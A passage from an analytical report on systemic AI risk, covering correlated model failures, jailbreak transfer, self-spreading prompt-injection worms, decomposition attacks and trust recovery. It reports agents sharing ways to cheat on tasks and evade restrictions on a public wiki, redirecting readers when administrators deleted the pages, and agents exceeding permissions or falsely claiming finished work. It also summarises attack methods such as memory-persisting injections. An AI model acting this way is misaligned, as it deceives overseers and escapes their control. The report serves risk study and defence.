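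The heavy tail in the insurance study is compatible with ordinary crime costing more overall, because the study includes only events with several insured victims and leaves out millions of individual frauds. Insurance data also omit losses below the policy's deductible and cap those above its limit. Omitting small losses can greatly overstate the share of the largest incidents. Suppose 1,000 recorded incidents cost $1 billion in total, and the ten largest account for 66% of it. If two million people also lost $500 each and reported nothing, the true total is $2 billion, and the ten largest account for 33%.

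Small failures can also make a large one possible. Suppose an injected instruction makes an agent reveal an employee's password, and resetting it costs $50. If one stolen password in 10,000 lets a gang carry out a $10 million ransomware attack, each theft carries another $1,000 of expected harm. Someone who sorts losses by size would count the theft as $50 and the $10 million as a severe failure, while someone who traces causes would put the expected harm of the theft at $1,050. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that stolen credentials can lead to ransomware but calculate the two separately for simplicity. They recommend that later models include the links between stages.

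Expected harm can therefore include both small and severe failures, and part of the dispute is about what to measure. But people could still disagree if every harm were measured perfectly, because a sum of expected harm treats $200 billion lost in one week the same as $1 billion a year for two centuries. A society might recover from the first and barely notice the second, so supporters of the single-event view can reasonably give the sudden loss more weight. A pandemic that began with a jailbreak would be a better example for them than insured cyber losses, because nobody can undo deaths. Insurers have survived very large losses, including five natural disasters in the past 20 years that each cost more than $100 billion, by Henderson and colleagues' count.

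### What the view predicts

If a few severe failures outweigh the many small ones, the largest 1% of successful attacks on AI systems should account for most of the harm, even after researchers use surveys to add unreported losses. Yearly totals should vary widely, with one or two bad years exceeding all the others combined. If the largest attacks' share of the harm fell steadily as researchers counted small losses better, that would weaken the case for this view.

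If this view is right, severe failures should also be largely independent of minor ones. Organisations that suffer a severe attack should have had no more hijacked payments or leaked passwords beforehand than similar organisations that escaped, and halving the number of minor failures should leave the rate of severe ones about the same. Investigators could check this by tracing each severe attack back to its first step. If most began with a failure that somebody had dismissed as minor, preventing small failures would be one of the best ways to prevent large ones. Failures that spread through shared models would be harder to count, because thousands of small losses might be part of one event.

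Years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a severe failure were 5% a year, there would still be about a 60% chance of going a decade without one. Red teams could provide evidence sooner if developers published how long skilled people need to get a full set of dangerous requests answered, and how many answers each kind of harm requires. If that time rose from days to months over successive models, the danger from a single jailbreak would be shrinking, except for harms that need only a few answers.

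## Do failures stay separate or spread together?

In the basic sum of 36,500 minor failures a year, every hijacked payment is a separate loss. But many systems may fail together because they share a weakness, and one hijacked agent may pass the attack to the next. An attacker may also combine many harmless-looking pieces into something harmful. The absorption view depends on these links being weak, since a bank can plan for losses that arrive at a steady rate, while the accumulation view depends on them being strong. Supporters of the single-event view can also accept strong links, and would count ten thousand linked losses as one severe failure.

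### One weakness, many users

A few models, mostly from the United States and China, now run applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a single vulnerability can cause failures in several of these sectors at once. The software around a model can also be a shared weakness. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain tasks when the user clicked but never checked that the click was real, so any other extension in the browser could fake one and make Claude read the user's email.

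Individual companies have little reason to fix this kind of dependence. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that a bank can see which model it uses but not how many other banks use the same one. Britain's Financial Policy Committee has said that reliance on a few model suppliers could create risk for the whole financial system.

Statisticians have a simple formula for the effect of shared risk. Suppose that n users face equal risks, that each user's yearly loss has variance σ², and that the losses of any two users have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is

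nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the losses are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of the yearly total is nσ². With a million users and a correlation of only 0.001, the variance is about 1,001 times as large. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so yearly totals are spread about 32 times as widely as they would be if the losses were independent.

Even a little sharing can produce such a correlation. Suppose attacks on a million users harm 100 of them in an average year. If each user's risk were independent, nearly every year would have between 70 and 130 victims. If instead one attack a decade harms 1,000 users and no one is harmed in the other nine years, the average is still 100 a year, but the correlation (ρ) is about 0.0009 and the standard deviation is 30 times as large. When outbreaks are this rare, ρ is roughly the share of users that one outbreak hits, which here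 is one in a thousand.

Correlation by itself doesn't change the average loss, which limits how much it supports the accumulation view. A thousand victims in one year lose as much as 100 a year for ten years, unless crowding makes each loss larger. This sometimes happens, as when an overloaded fraud desk freezes stolen payments too late. Even perfect correlation can't push the total above what everyone has to lose. At $500 per victim, an attack would have to hit 200 million users to cost $100 billion.

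*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation between failures of agents that share a base model near one. In the outbreak example, this would require an attack that hits almost every agent. Agents that share a model still read different pages and have different permissions, so a value near one seems far too high for ordinary attacks. It may be a sensible worst case for a bank deciding how much money to hold in reserve.

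### How well attacks transfer between models

Using several models would protect a society if attacks that worked on one failed against the others. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, using attacks from the public prompt-injection contest described earlier. They took 2,679 attacks that had worked at least once and ran them against all 13 models in the contest and two more.

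Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to hijack, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easier targets, never worked on Opus 4.5. With small changes, one template that told the model it was inside a simulation succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

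So using a variety of models stops many crude attacks but few of the best ones. But the best attacks were rare, and contest conditions probably exaggerated how well they transfer, because contestants could adapt a trick from one model to another and see the whole conversation in which their text would appear. All the models in the contest date from 2025 or earlier.

Jailbreaks transfer less predictably. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 openly available models and collected ten answers to each. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless prompts internally. A prompt that worked strongly on one model would probably work on a very similar model, but might or might not work on a dissimilar one.

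A second experiment had a more worrying result. The researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks written for the imitator then worked better on the original. An attacker could therefore practise on a private copy, where no company can see the failed attempts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) calls transfer a major vulnerability because attackers can develop a jailbreak on an open model and reuse it on a closed one.

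AI developers often train models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) studied whether this makes models vulnerable to the same attacks. They counted how many different attacks it took to break every model in a group. Breaking eight models would take one attack if they all shared a weakness, and about eight if they were unrelated.

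| Group of models | Before shared training | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five companies | 5.4 attacks | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.3 attacks | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Testing models one at a time can miss much of this change. In a third group, made up of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of them fell by 15%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only about 5%. These experiments gave the attacker full access to the models' inner workings, which a criminal attacking a commercial product would lack. The counts are also upper limits, because a better search might have found attacks that each broke more models.

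### Do models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have more data on ordinary errors than on attacks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models with no obvious connection.

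Kim and colleagues also simulated job markets in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models must reflect real differences between applicants. But an applicant whom one model undervalues is less likely to be judged differently by another employer than the number of employers suggests.

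More recent studies of other tasks found similar patterns. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than would be expected by chance. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from one company. The paper concludes that buying from more suppliers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failure.

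That conclusion goes too far when applied to attacks. Models may give the same wrong answer because a question is misleading, without anyone having defeated a safeguard. In the injection contest, the choice of supplier mattered a great deal, because the Claude models resisted most of the attacks that had beaten weaker models. Still, the evidence on errors suggests that any two leading models are more alike than their brand names imply, and that they will probably become more alike as they improve.

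### Attacks that copy themselves

A shared weakness lets an attacker hit many targets, but the attacker still has to reach each one. A self-spreading attack gets its victims to do that work. Let R be the average number of other agents that each hijacked agent hijacks in turn. One original failure leads to R more, then R², then R³, and if R is below 1 the total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is above 1, the outbreak grows until it runs short of targets. In the simplest epidemic model, where agents meet at random, the share z of agents it eventually reaches satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

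| R | What one original failure leads to |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 hijacked agents in total |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 58% of all agents, if the outbreak takes off |
| 2 | 80% of all agents, if it takes off |

Whether failures could spread enough to cause large societal harm depends almost entirely on whether R is above or below 1. To do that much harm, the number of failures in the basic sum would have to grow about 5,500-fold. With R below 1, that would take a value of 0.9998. An outbreak with an R of 2 among 250 million connected agents would be enough, because it would reach about 200 million of them.

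Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built the best-known early example in 2024 and called it Morris II, after an internet worm of 1988. They used email assistants that stored incoming messages and consulted them when writing new ones, so a malicious message could end up in later emails and reach new people. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits this work with showing that such attacks are feasible, and *Prompt Infection* with showing that malicious instructions can pass directly between cooperating agents.

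Experiments have since become more realistic. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on a closed network of agents running OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations. The attack made an agent save the attacker's instructions in its settings and pass them to other agents. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials and spread through chains of up to five agents. If each hijacked agent met five others and the success rate held, it would hijack about three of them, giving an R of about 3. But nobody knows how many others a typical agent meets, and the instructions tended to degrade as models reworded them.

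Shared files can carry an attack between assistants that never communicate. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an assistant reads a poisoned report, keeps the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory, and later copies them into a new file for its user's colleague, whose own assistant then reads it. The researchers simulated groups of 30 assistants and gave poisoned files to three assistants in each group. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average.

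The number of infected assistants rose by only about one every two time steps, even though an R above 1 suggests explosive growth, because an assistant could catch the attack only when its user asked it to read an infected file. Such an outbreak would be slow but hard to end. One file was still infecting new readers 41 steps after an assistant wrote it, so clearing an assistant's memory would help only until it opened the next infected file. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, security experts quoted by Willison (2025), describe the general problem: "Stateful systems can't forget attacks". This is somewhat too pessimistic, since a simple classifier in the experiment recognised every memory infected by the main attack, though it also flagged four of 24 harmless ones.

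The simulations favored the attacker in other ways. All the assistants in a group ran the same model, and the researchers tuned a separate attack for each model, which took 4,002 test runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The simulated users followed a fixed schedule, so none of them could stop sharing files after noticing something strange. The main version of the attack relied on an outside service that the attacker controlled, so a list of approved websites would have blocked it.

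*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found much less cause for concern when agents had to persuade one another openly. In a team of six coding agents, one tried to win the others over to a cause. Benign causes such as protecting whales spread more easily than harmful ones such as AI supremacy, which three of the six models tested rejected every time. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. The researchers concluded that the risk is real but limited for now.

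OpenAI found self-copying prompt injections while testing its own models with an automated attacker. In the published examples, an agent obeyed the attacker and also copied the malicious text into an email, a file or a message. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, notes that each example shows one agent making a copy, with no chain of victims, and that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation.

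Evidence from the open internet is thinner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus* counted 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours, but that is not a count of agents that obeyed them. According to 凤凰网's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programmers' wiki, where they told one another how to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions. When the site's administrators began deleting these pages in alphabetical order, one agent directed readers to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. This was misconduct by the agents rather than an attack, but it shows that a public web page can pass behaviour between agents that nobody meant to connect, and an attacker could use the same route.

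### Harmless answers that combine

Attackers can also do serious harm without a single obvious failure, by dividing a forbidden job into questions that look innocent and combining the answers themselves. Suppose a model answers 10% of requests for a complete forbidden plan, but 95% of requests for each of its ten parts. An attacker who asks for each part once gets all ten about 60% of the time.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov and colleagues measured how much a model's permitted answers improve an attacker's guess at a forbidden one. Splitting a forbidden question into permitted ones extracted dangerous knowledge from a restricted model more effectively than ordinary jailbreaks did. They also proved that any defence that limits this leakage must make the model less useful, because the same answers help honest users.

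Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested a version with two models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). A strong model with good safeguards did the difficult but harmless part of a task, and a weak model with poor safeguards did the easy but harmful part. Together, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced code with a deliberate security hole 43% of the time, compared with at most 3% for either model alone. Both models are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on a flaw in either. The result illustrates Großmann's argument that making each system safe doesn't make the whole safe.

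A company that reviews each customer's requests together might notice the pattern, but not if the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts or companies. The attacker still has to know how to divide the job and how to recognise a wrong answer, which is often the part that needs expertise. The result also fits the single-event view better than the accumulation view, because the many small steps do no damage until they lead to one large harm.

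Leaked personal data still fits the accumulation view. Ten stolen facts about a person form 45 pairs and 20 facts form 190, so the opportunities for impersonation can grow faster than the number of leaks. Most pairs are useless to a thief, and nobody has measured how many are useful.

### What keeps failures apart

Dependence on a few models also gives defenders an advantage, because one company can protect millions of users with one update. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker built to find weaknesses before release. After training against it, GPT-5.6 Sol failed OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier, and it resisted 99.95% of the attacker's direct injections across a wider set of tests (IT Brief UK). R is roughly the number of agents that each hijacked agent reaches multiplied by the chance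 of fooling each one. If the sixfold improvement carried over to self-spreading attacks, it would reduce an R of 3 to 0.5, and an outbreak that would have reached most agents would hijack about two.

The result may not carry over, because OpenAI tested direct injections from an attacker that the model had trained against. The speed of repair also matters, because an outbreak that doubles every day grows 128-fold in a week. Companies sometimes fix flaws before they become public. Cross reports that Salesforce had fixed three flaws in its Agentforce agents by 19 August 2026, over a month before the security company Zenity Labs disclosed them. Models that people download and run themselves are harder to protect, because nobody can force the owners to update.

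Differences between products also slow attacks down. Dziemian and colleagues separately ranked the three most effective tactics against agents that use tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer screen. Only one tactic appeared on more than one list. An attack that works on a coding assistant may fail against a shopping agent, even if both run on the same model.

Restricting an agent's permissions could stop self-spreading attacks almost completely. OpenClaw has a sandbox, a setting that limits what the agent can do on its owner's computer, and switching it on stopped Zhang and colleagues' attack every time. But none of the public configurations they examined had switched on the controls that would stop the attack from spreading. This does not support the absorption view, according to which people will take precautions that are easy and available. Making the safe settings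 the default would probably achieve more than advising people to switch them on.

Defenders could also focus on the few agents that cause most of the spread. In the shared-file simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the busiest 20% caused 69% of transmissions. If screening blocked every transmission from that 20%, an R of 2.1 would fall to about 0.65. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the most widely read assistant in its group, so a company might be able to predict which ones to watch.

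### How insurers judge linked losses

Insurers lose money if they misjudge correlation, so their decisions are useful evidence. An insurer normally becomes safer as it gains customers. With risks like those in the earlier example, yearly totals would vary around the average by about 10% for a million independent customers and 1% for 100 million. With a correlation of 0.001 between customers, the totals would vary by more than 300% in both cases, so growth would give no protection.

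Some insurers seem to fear this. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for an AI supplier's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

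In 2025 other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began to cover losses from faulty AI tools through a start-up called Armilla, and another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, set out to insure AI agents. A policy limit caps what the insurer pays each customer but doesn't stop thousands of customers from claiming in the same week. Companies that sell this cover must believe they can keep the number of linked claims manageable, at least while they have few customers.

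The exclusions show that some insurers consider linked AI losses possible and hard to price, but not that such losses are likely. Insurers also exclude risks when they lack data, and most of the claims they worry about, such as bad advice, defamation and copyright infringement, involve no attacker. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions it had requested. Prices would be more informative than exclusions. If insurers charged much more to cover 1,000 companies that use the same model than 1,000 that use a mix of models, the difference would show how closely linked they expect the losses to be.

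### Measurements that would settle the point

AI companies could estimate correlation from records of successful attacks. If victims are independent, the variance of the yearly count is about equal to its average. In the example of one outbreak a decade, the variance is about 900 times the average. Using weekly counts, researchers could get an answer within a year or two if they allowed for growth in the number of users, which also makes the counts vary. A ratio of variance to average that stayed close to 1 would strongly support the absorption view.

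Researchers need to test repeatedly whether attacks that work on one current product also work on others, with the products' safeguards in place. The organisers of the injection contest have held further rounds, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They could publish the number of different attacks needed to break all the leading models in each round. If that number fell towards one, buying from several suppliers would no longer offer much protection.

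R is harder to measure because it depends on how people use their agents as well as on the model. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that researchers have to estimate R for each deployment and cannot infer it from a one-step test. A company could, with its staff's consent, place a harmless marked instruction in a shared file and count how many assistants pass it on. An average R below 0.5 across many ordinary workplaces would mean spread at most doubles the number of failures. An average above 1 in workplaces with normal safeguards would mean one poisoned file could reach most of an organisation before anyone noticed.

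To test the risk from combined answers, red teams could attempt the same forbidden project twice, once by asking for it directly and once by splitting it into innocent questions across several companies' models. The danger would be mostly theoretical if splitting rarely helped people without expert knowledge. But if splitting made beginners much more likely to succeed, companies would have to share information about suspicious customers to have any chance of noticing them.

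## Does the damage heal between attacks?

Even a widespread attack causes lasting harm to society only if some of the damage remains when the next attack arrives. The absorption and accumulation views differ on whether repair keeps up with the attacks, and two small models illustrate the assumptions behind each view.

### Two models of repair

Suppose attacks add an amount of harm h every month, and people repair a fixed fraction r of whatever damage exists. Damage D stops growing when monthly repair equals monthly harm, which happens at

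D = h/r

With h = 1, damage settles at 10 if people repair 10% a month and at 50 if they repair 2%. Doubling the attacks doubles that level, and if the attacks stop, the damage fades. No level of attack causes a collapse. This matches the absorption view, although a low repair rate would leave a society with a lot of permanent damage while the attacks continue.

Early figures might not show which repair rate applies. Starting from zero, damage after one year would be about 7 with 10% repair and 11 with 2% repair. After five years, it would be about 10 and 35.

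In the second model, damage interferes with repair. Let D be the percentage of an office's capacity that attacks have knocked out. Staff need working systems to fix broken ones, so the monthly repair is

0.1 × D × (1 − D/100)

Repair is slow when there is little damage to fix or when little still works. It peaks at 2.5 a month, when damage (D) is 50. If attacks add 2 a month (h = 2), damage starting from zero settles near 28. If they add 2.6, harm always exceeds repair and damage rises without limit, which for a real office means until nothing works.

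| Monthly harm (h) | Damage settles at | Sudden extra damage needed to start a collapse | Time to repair half of a small setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 77 | 9 months |
| 2 | 28 | 45 | 15 months |
| 2.4 | 40 | 20 | 34 months |
| 2.6 | Never settles | None | Does not apply |

The third column matches Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that small failures reduce the size of the shock needed for collapse. Raising h from 1 to 2.4 does not make the office collapse, but it reduces the shock needed for collapse to about a quarter of its previous size. A collapse is also harder to reverse than to prevent. Once damage reaches 80, the office repairs only 1.6 a month, so cutting the harm back to 2 would no longer save it.

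A collapse in this model can be very slow. At h = 2.6, damage takes about 23 years to reach 100 and stays between 40 and 60 for about 13 of them. Anyone measuring it during those 13 years would find the damage bad but nearly stable, and might reasonably conclude that society had absorbed the attacks.

Neither model shows whether real damage heals between attacks, because the answer is built into each model's formula for repair. The second also leaves out help from outside. A damaged office can borrow staff from another town or get emergency money, so repair may speed up as damage grows. Useful evidence would show how quickly each kind of damage heals and whether repeated attacks slow the healing.

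### Money and personal data

Financial damage usually heals fastest, through refunds and insurance, as long as banks and insurers can rebuild their reserves from fees and premiums. If insurers exclude AI-related losses, as some have asked to do, victims will bear more of the losses themselves, and a small company may fail before it can recover.

Leaked personal data, by contrast, stays leaked. If attackers exposed the birth dates of a random 2% of a population every year, they would have about a third of all birth dates after 20 years.

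Even this damage has limits. A second theft of the same birth date adds little, and institutions can make stolen facts less useful. If a bank stops accepting birth dates as proof of identity, it removes much of the harm from every past leak of them. For company secrets, Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping some false documents on the servers so that a thief cannot tell which ones to believe. Neither remedy helps someone whose medical history or private messages have leaked, because the exposure itself is the harm.

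### Trust in government after cyberattacks

Lost trust matters more to the accumulation view than lost money, because a distrustful public may ignore official advice in a crisis. The political scientists Miguel Alberto Gomez and Ryan Shandler discuss this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Conflict and the Erosion of Trust*. They cite Jacquelyn Schneider, another scholar of cyber conflict, who compares cyberattacks to termites eating away at a democracy's foundations.

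The researchers' own evidence comes from a ransomware attack that disabled 30 servers at Düsseldorf's university hospital in September 2020. Within a few weeks, they surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state. They report that 83% had lost some trust and 32% had lost nearly all confidence.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the attack, because nobody had asked the same people beforehand. It is better to compare people who knew about the attack with similar people who did not. Those who knew scored about 0.2 points lower on a six-point scale, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4. The scale measured confidence that the authorities could prevent future cyberattacks, not trust in government generally. Someone who has just learned that criminals shut down a hospital has good reason to be less confident of that.

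A survey conducted in a single week cannot show how long the loss of trust lasted, though Gomez and Shandler call it "enduring". Their explanation through emotions also leaves most of the drop unexplained. Anger at the attackers raised confidence by about 0.07 points and dread lowered it by about 0.06, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Knowledge may limit the damage. People who knew more details of the attack felt less dread. *Trust at Risk* (2024), which also uses a survey of 707 Germans after the Düsseldorf attack, reports that trust was highest among people who lived near the hospital and lowest among those who lived far away. It suggests that those who lived far away relied on abstract ideas about cyberattacks that did not match what had happened.

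Experiments give conflicting results:

- Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti (2024), in *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, showed simulated attacks on critical infrastructure to 607 people in the United States, 594 in Britain and 627 in Israel. The attacks did not reduce trust in the government's ability to protect people. In the United States they increased it, by making people angry.
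- Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025), in *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, showed fictional news reports to more than 3,000 American voters around the 2024 election. Reports of cyberattacks reduced trust in the election, even when the target was something unrelated, such as the power grid.

The results may differ because the questions differed. People can rally behind a government under attack and still doubt that a voting machine counted correctly. In the election study, belief in an accurate count fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among those who had voted by mail. An attack on one system damaged confidence in another, which favours the accumulation view. But the voters were reacting to fresh, alarming reports, and the experiment does not show whether they felt the same a month later.

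*Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people just before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, and found that people tended to interpret the attack in line with the fears they already had. An attack may therefore deepen distrust among people who are already worried while barely affecting others. A national average could hide this difference.

The best evidence on how long the damage lasts is about trust in one company, Facebook. Sabherwal (2026), in *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches*, compared Facebook users whose data had gone to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica with users whose data had not. Victims at first trusted Facebook less and were less willing to keep using it, but these differences had largely disappeared within six months. If "largely" means 90%, the gap closed by about 32% a month. At that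 rate, the loss of trust from monthly breaches would level off at about three times the loss from one breach, provided that repetition did not slow the recovery.

That last condition is doubtful, because the recovery did not seem to come from anything Facebook had fixed. Sabherwal attributes it largely to users' dependence on the platform, since leaving meant losing touch with friends. The victims' data also remained stolen after their attitudes had recovered. Citizens depend even more on a benefits office than users do on Facebook, so their continued use of a public service is weak evidence that they trust it. They may obey its rules less willingly, or turn against it when an alternative appears.

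### Trust in AI systems

People seem to judge AI systems as a group. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, of reactions to mistakes in government services such as benefits and policing. People generalised more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a human official's. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes similar research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A hijacked shopping agent could therefore reduce trust in a tax office's chatbot that nobody has attacked, so carelessness by some developers would also hurt those who had been careful.

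Direct experience can have the opposite effect. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of agents about failures such as an agent exceeding its permissions or falsely claiming to have finished a job. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who found it plausible but had not experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. These users seem to have absorbed the failures, much as supporters of the absorption view would expect.

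The sample favours that result. Mittal and colleagues recruited people who still used agents often, so anyone who had given up after a bad experience was unlikely to take part. The failures were also mostly ordinary ones that involved no attacker. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposure of sensitive information had experienced it, and participants rated such failures among the most serious.

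Experiments with robots suggest that a good response speeds up recovery. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust returned almost to its earlier level when the robot explained itself, but only partly when it did not. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology and a sad face restored 44% of the trust lost in a first failure and 38% of the trust lost in a second. Trust began at 65.3 and ended at 61.0. The second recovery was weaker, as the accumulation view predicts, but the two failures happened in different tasks, so repetition may not have caused the difference. Both experiments also tracked trust over a short session, whereas the accumulation view concerns years.

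As agents begin to work in teams, their trust in one another matters too. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this trust with a game in which four agents had to assemble a password. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's part, but a wrong password killed whoever submitted it. Most of the models learned to check a reliable teammate 60% to 85% less than they would have checked a stranger.

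Trust recovered more slowly than it had formed, and consecutive failures damaged it more than widely spaced ones. After a teammate had failed twice in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at that teammate. When the same two failures were far apart, it directed 24%, about the same as for a teammate with no history. Chen ran each schedule of failures only ten times per model, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds more widely, an outbreak that hits many agents in one week would damage trust for longer than the same number of attacks spread over a year.

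### When losing trust is useful

Not every loss of trust is damage. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of CVs, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, because they trusted the agent's process and paid too little attention to its content. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a manipulated chatbot gave 15 people bad security advice. Their trust in it was related to how well they knew the task and how confident they were in their own judgement.

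When people trust agents this much, losing some of that trust is a form of repair. More than 90% of the people who perceived a risk in Li and colleagues' experiment said they would be more cautious afterwards. They may not follow through, because the researchers found that awareness of risk often failed to change behaviour. Some security warnings even increased trust, because people took them as a sign that the agent was being open with them.

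The right amount of caution depends on the stakes. Suppose that checking a purchase takes a minute, worth 33 cents at $20 an hour, and always catches an attack. If a successful attack costs $500, checking is worthwhile only when more than about one purchase in 1,500 would otherwise be successfully attacked. At the rate used in the illustrative calculation at the start of this report, one success in ten million tasks, checking every small purchase for attacks would cost far more than it saved. For an agent that can lose $50,000, the threshold drops to about one in 150,000. Checking also catches ordinary mistakes, which makes it more worthwhile in both cases.

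Too little trust can also do harm. In Chen's game, the model that never learned to trust its teammates did worst in every scenario with failures. Almost all its deaths came from the penalty for indecision, which removed a player at random whenever nobody submitted a password. An office that responds to a few forged claims by checking every claimant twice could similarly run out of time for genuine claims.

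### How organisations recover

Recovery time depends heavily on what counts as recovered. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) separates four stages: containing the harm, regaining control, restoring the technical systems, and restoring the state of society. The Düsseldorf attackers handed over the key to the locked files once police told them they had hit a hospital, but staff still had to repair the systems. Published accounts put the length of the disruption at anywhere from a few days to many weeks.

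Shared suppliers can make recovery much slower. In October 2023, ransomware hit Südwestfalen-IT, which ran computer systems for more than 70 German municipalities and districts. The attack severely disrupted public services for more than 1.6 million people for several months. That is large societal harm by this report's definition, although it came from one conventional attack. Outside help may also be scarce when a supplier fails, because a town cannot borrow systems from a neighbour that has lost the same ones.

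Trust between organisations needs repair too. In *Trust after Times of Cyber Crisis*, Nowak and Brandt followed German municipalities after cyberattacks, with 24 interviews in two rounds. They emphasise that deliberate efforts to repair trust could limit the damage. Repeated interviews can show a recovery stalling, but they do not provide a recovery rate for use in a model.

Researchers can't tell from a single attack whether repeated attacks exhaust staff or make them better at responding. Both effects could be large. Suppose five security workers have a combined 100 working days a month, and four incidents a month take 20 days each. That leaves 20 days for prevention. If one worker resigns, the incidents take up all 80 remaining days, and neglected prevention may lead to more incidents. But if the team gets 10% faster with each incident, then after seven incidents it handles them in about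 half the time. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to follow the same organisations through several attacks and record staff departures as well as repair times.

Mittal and colleagues found that changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term response to a failure, at 36% of responses from people who had experienced one. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Better instructions may be enough to prevent ordinary mistakes, but restricting permissions protects much better against attacks, because hidden text can override instructions. So people may learn from accidents, but the habits they learn could fail against attackers.

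### Measuring the capacity to recover

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring how well a country could cope with AI risks before a shock arrives. They group indicators under three headings:

- Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity covers the immediate response, including the supply of security professionals and how quickly organisations install software fixes.
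- Adaptive capacity covers slower changes, such as training, safer product design and security standards for essential services.

In the models above, vulnerability mostly raises h, coping capacity raises r, and adaptive capacity should improve both over time. A country could score badly on vulnerability and still do well if it repaired damage quickly.

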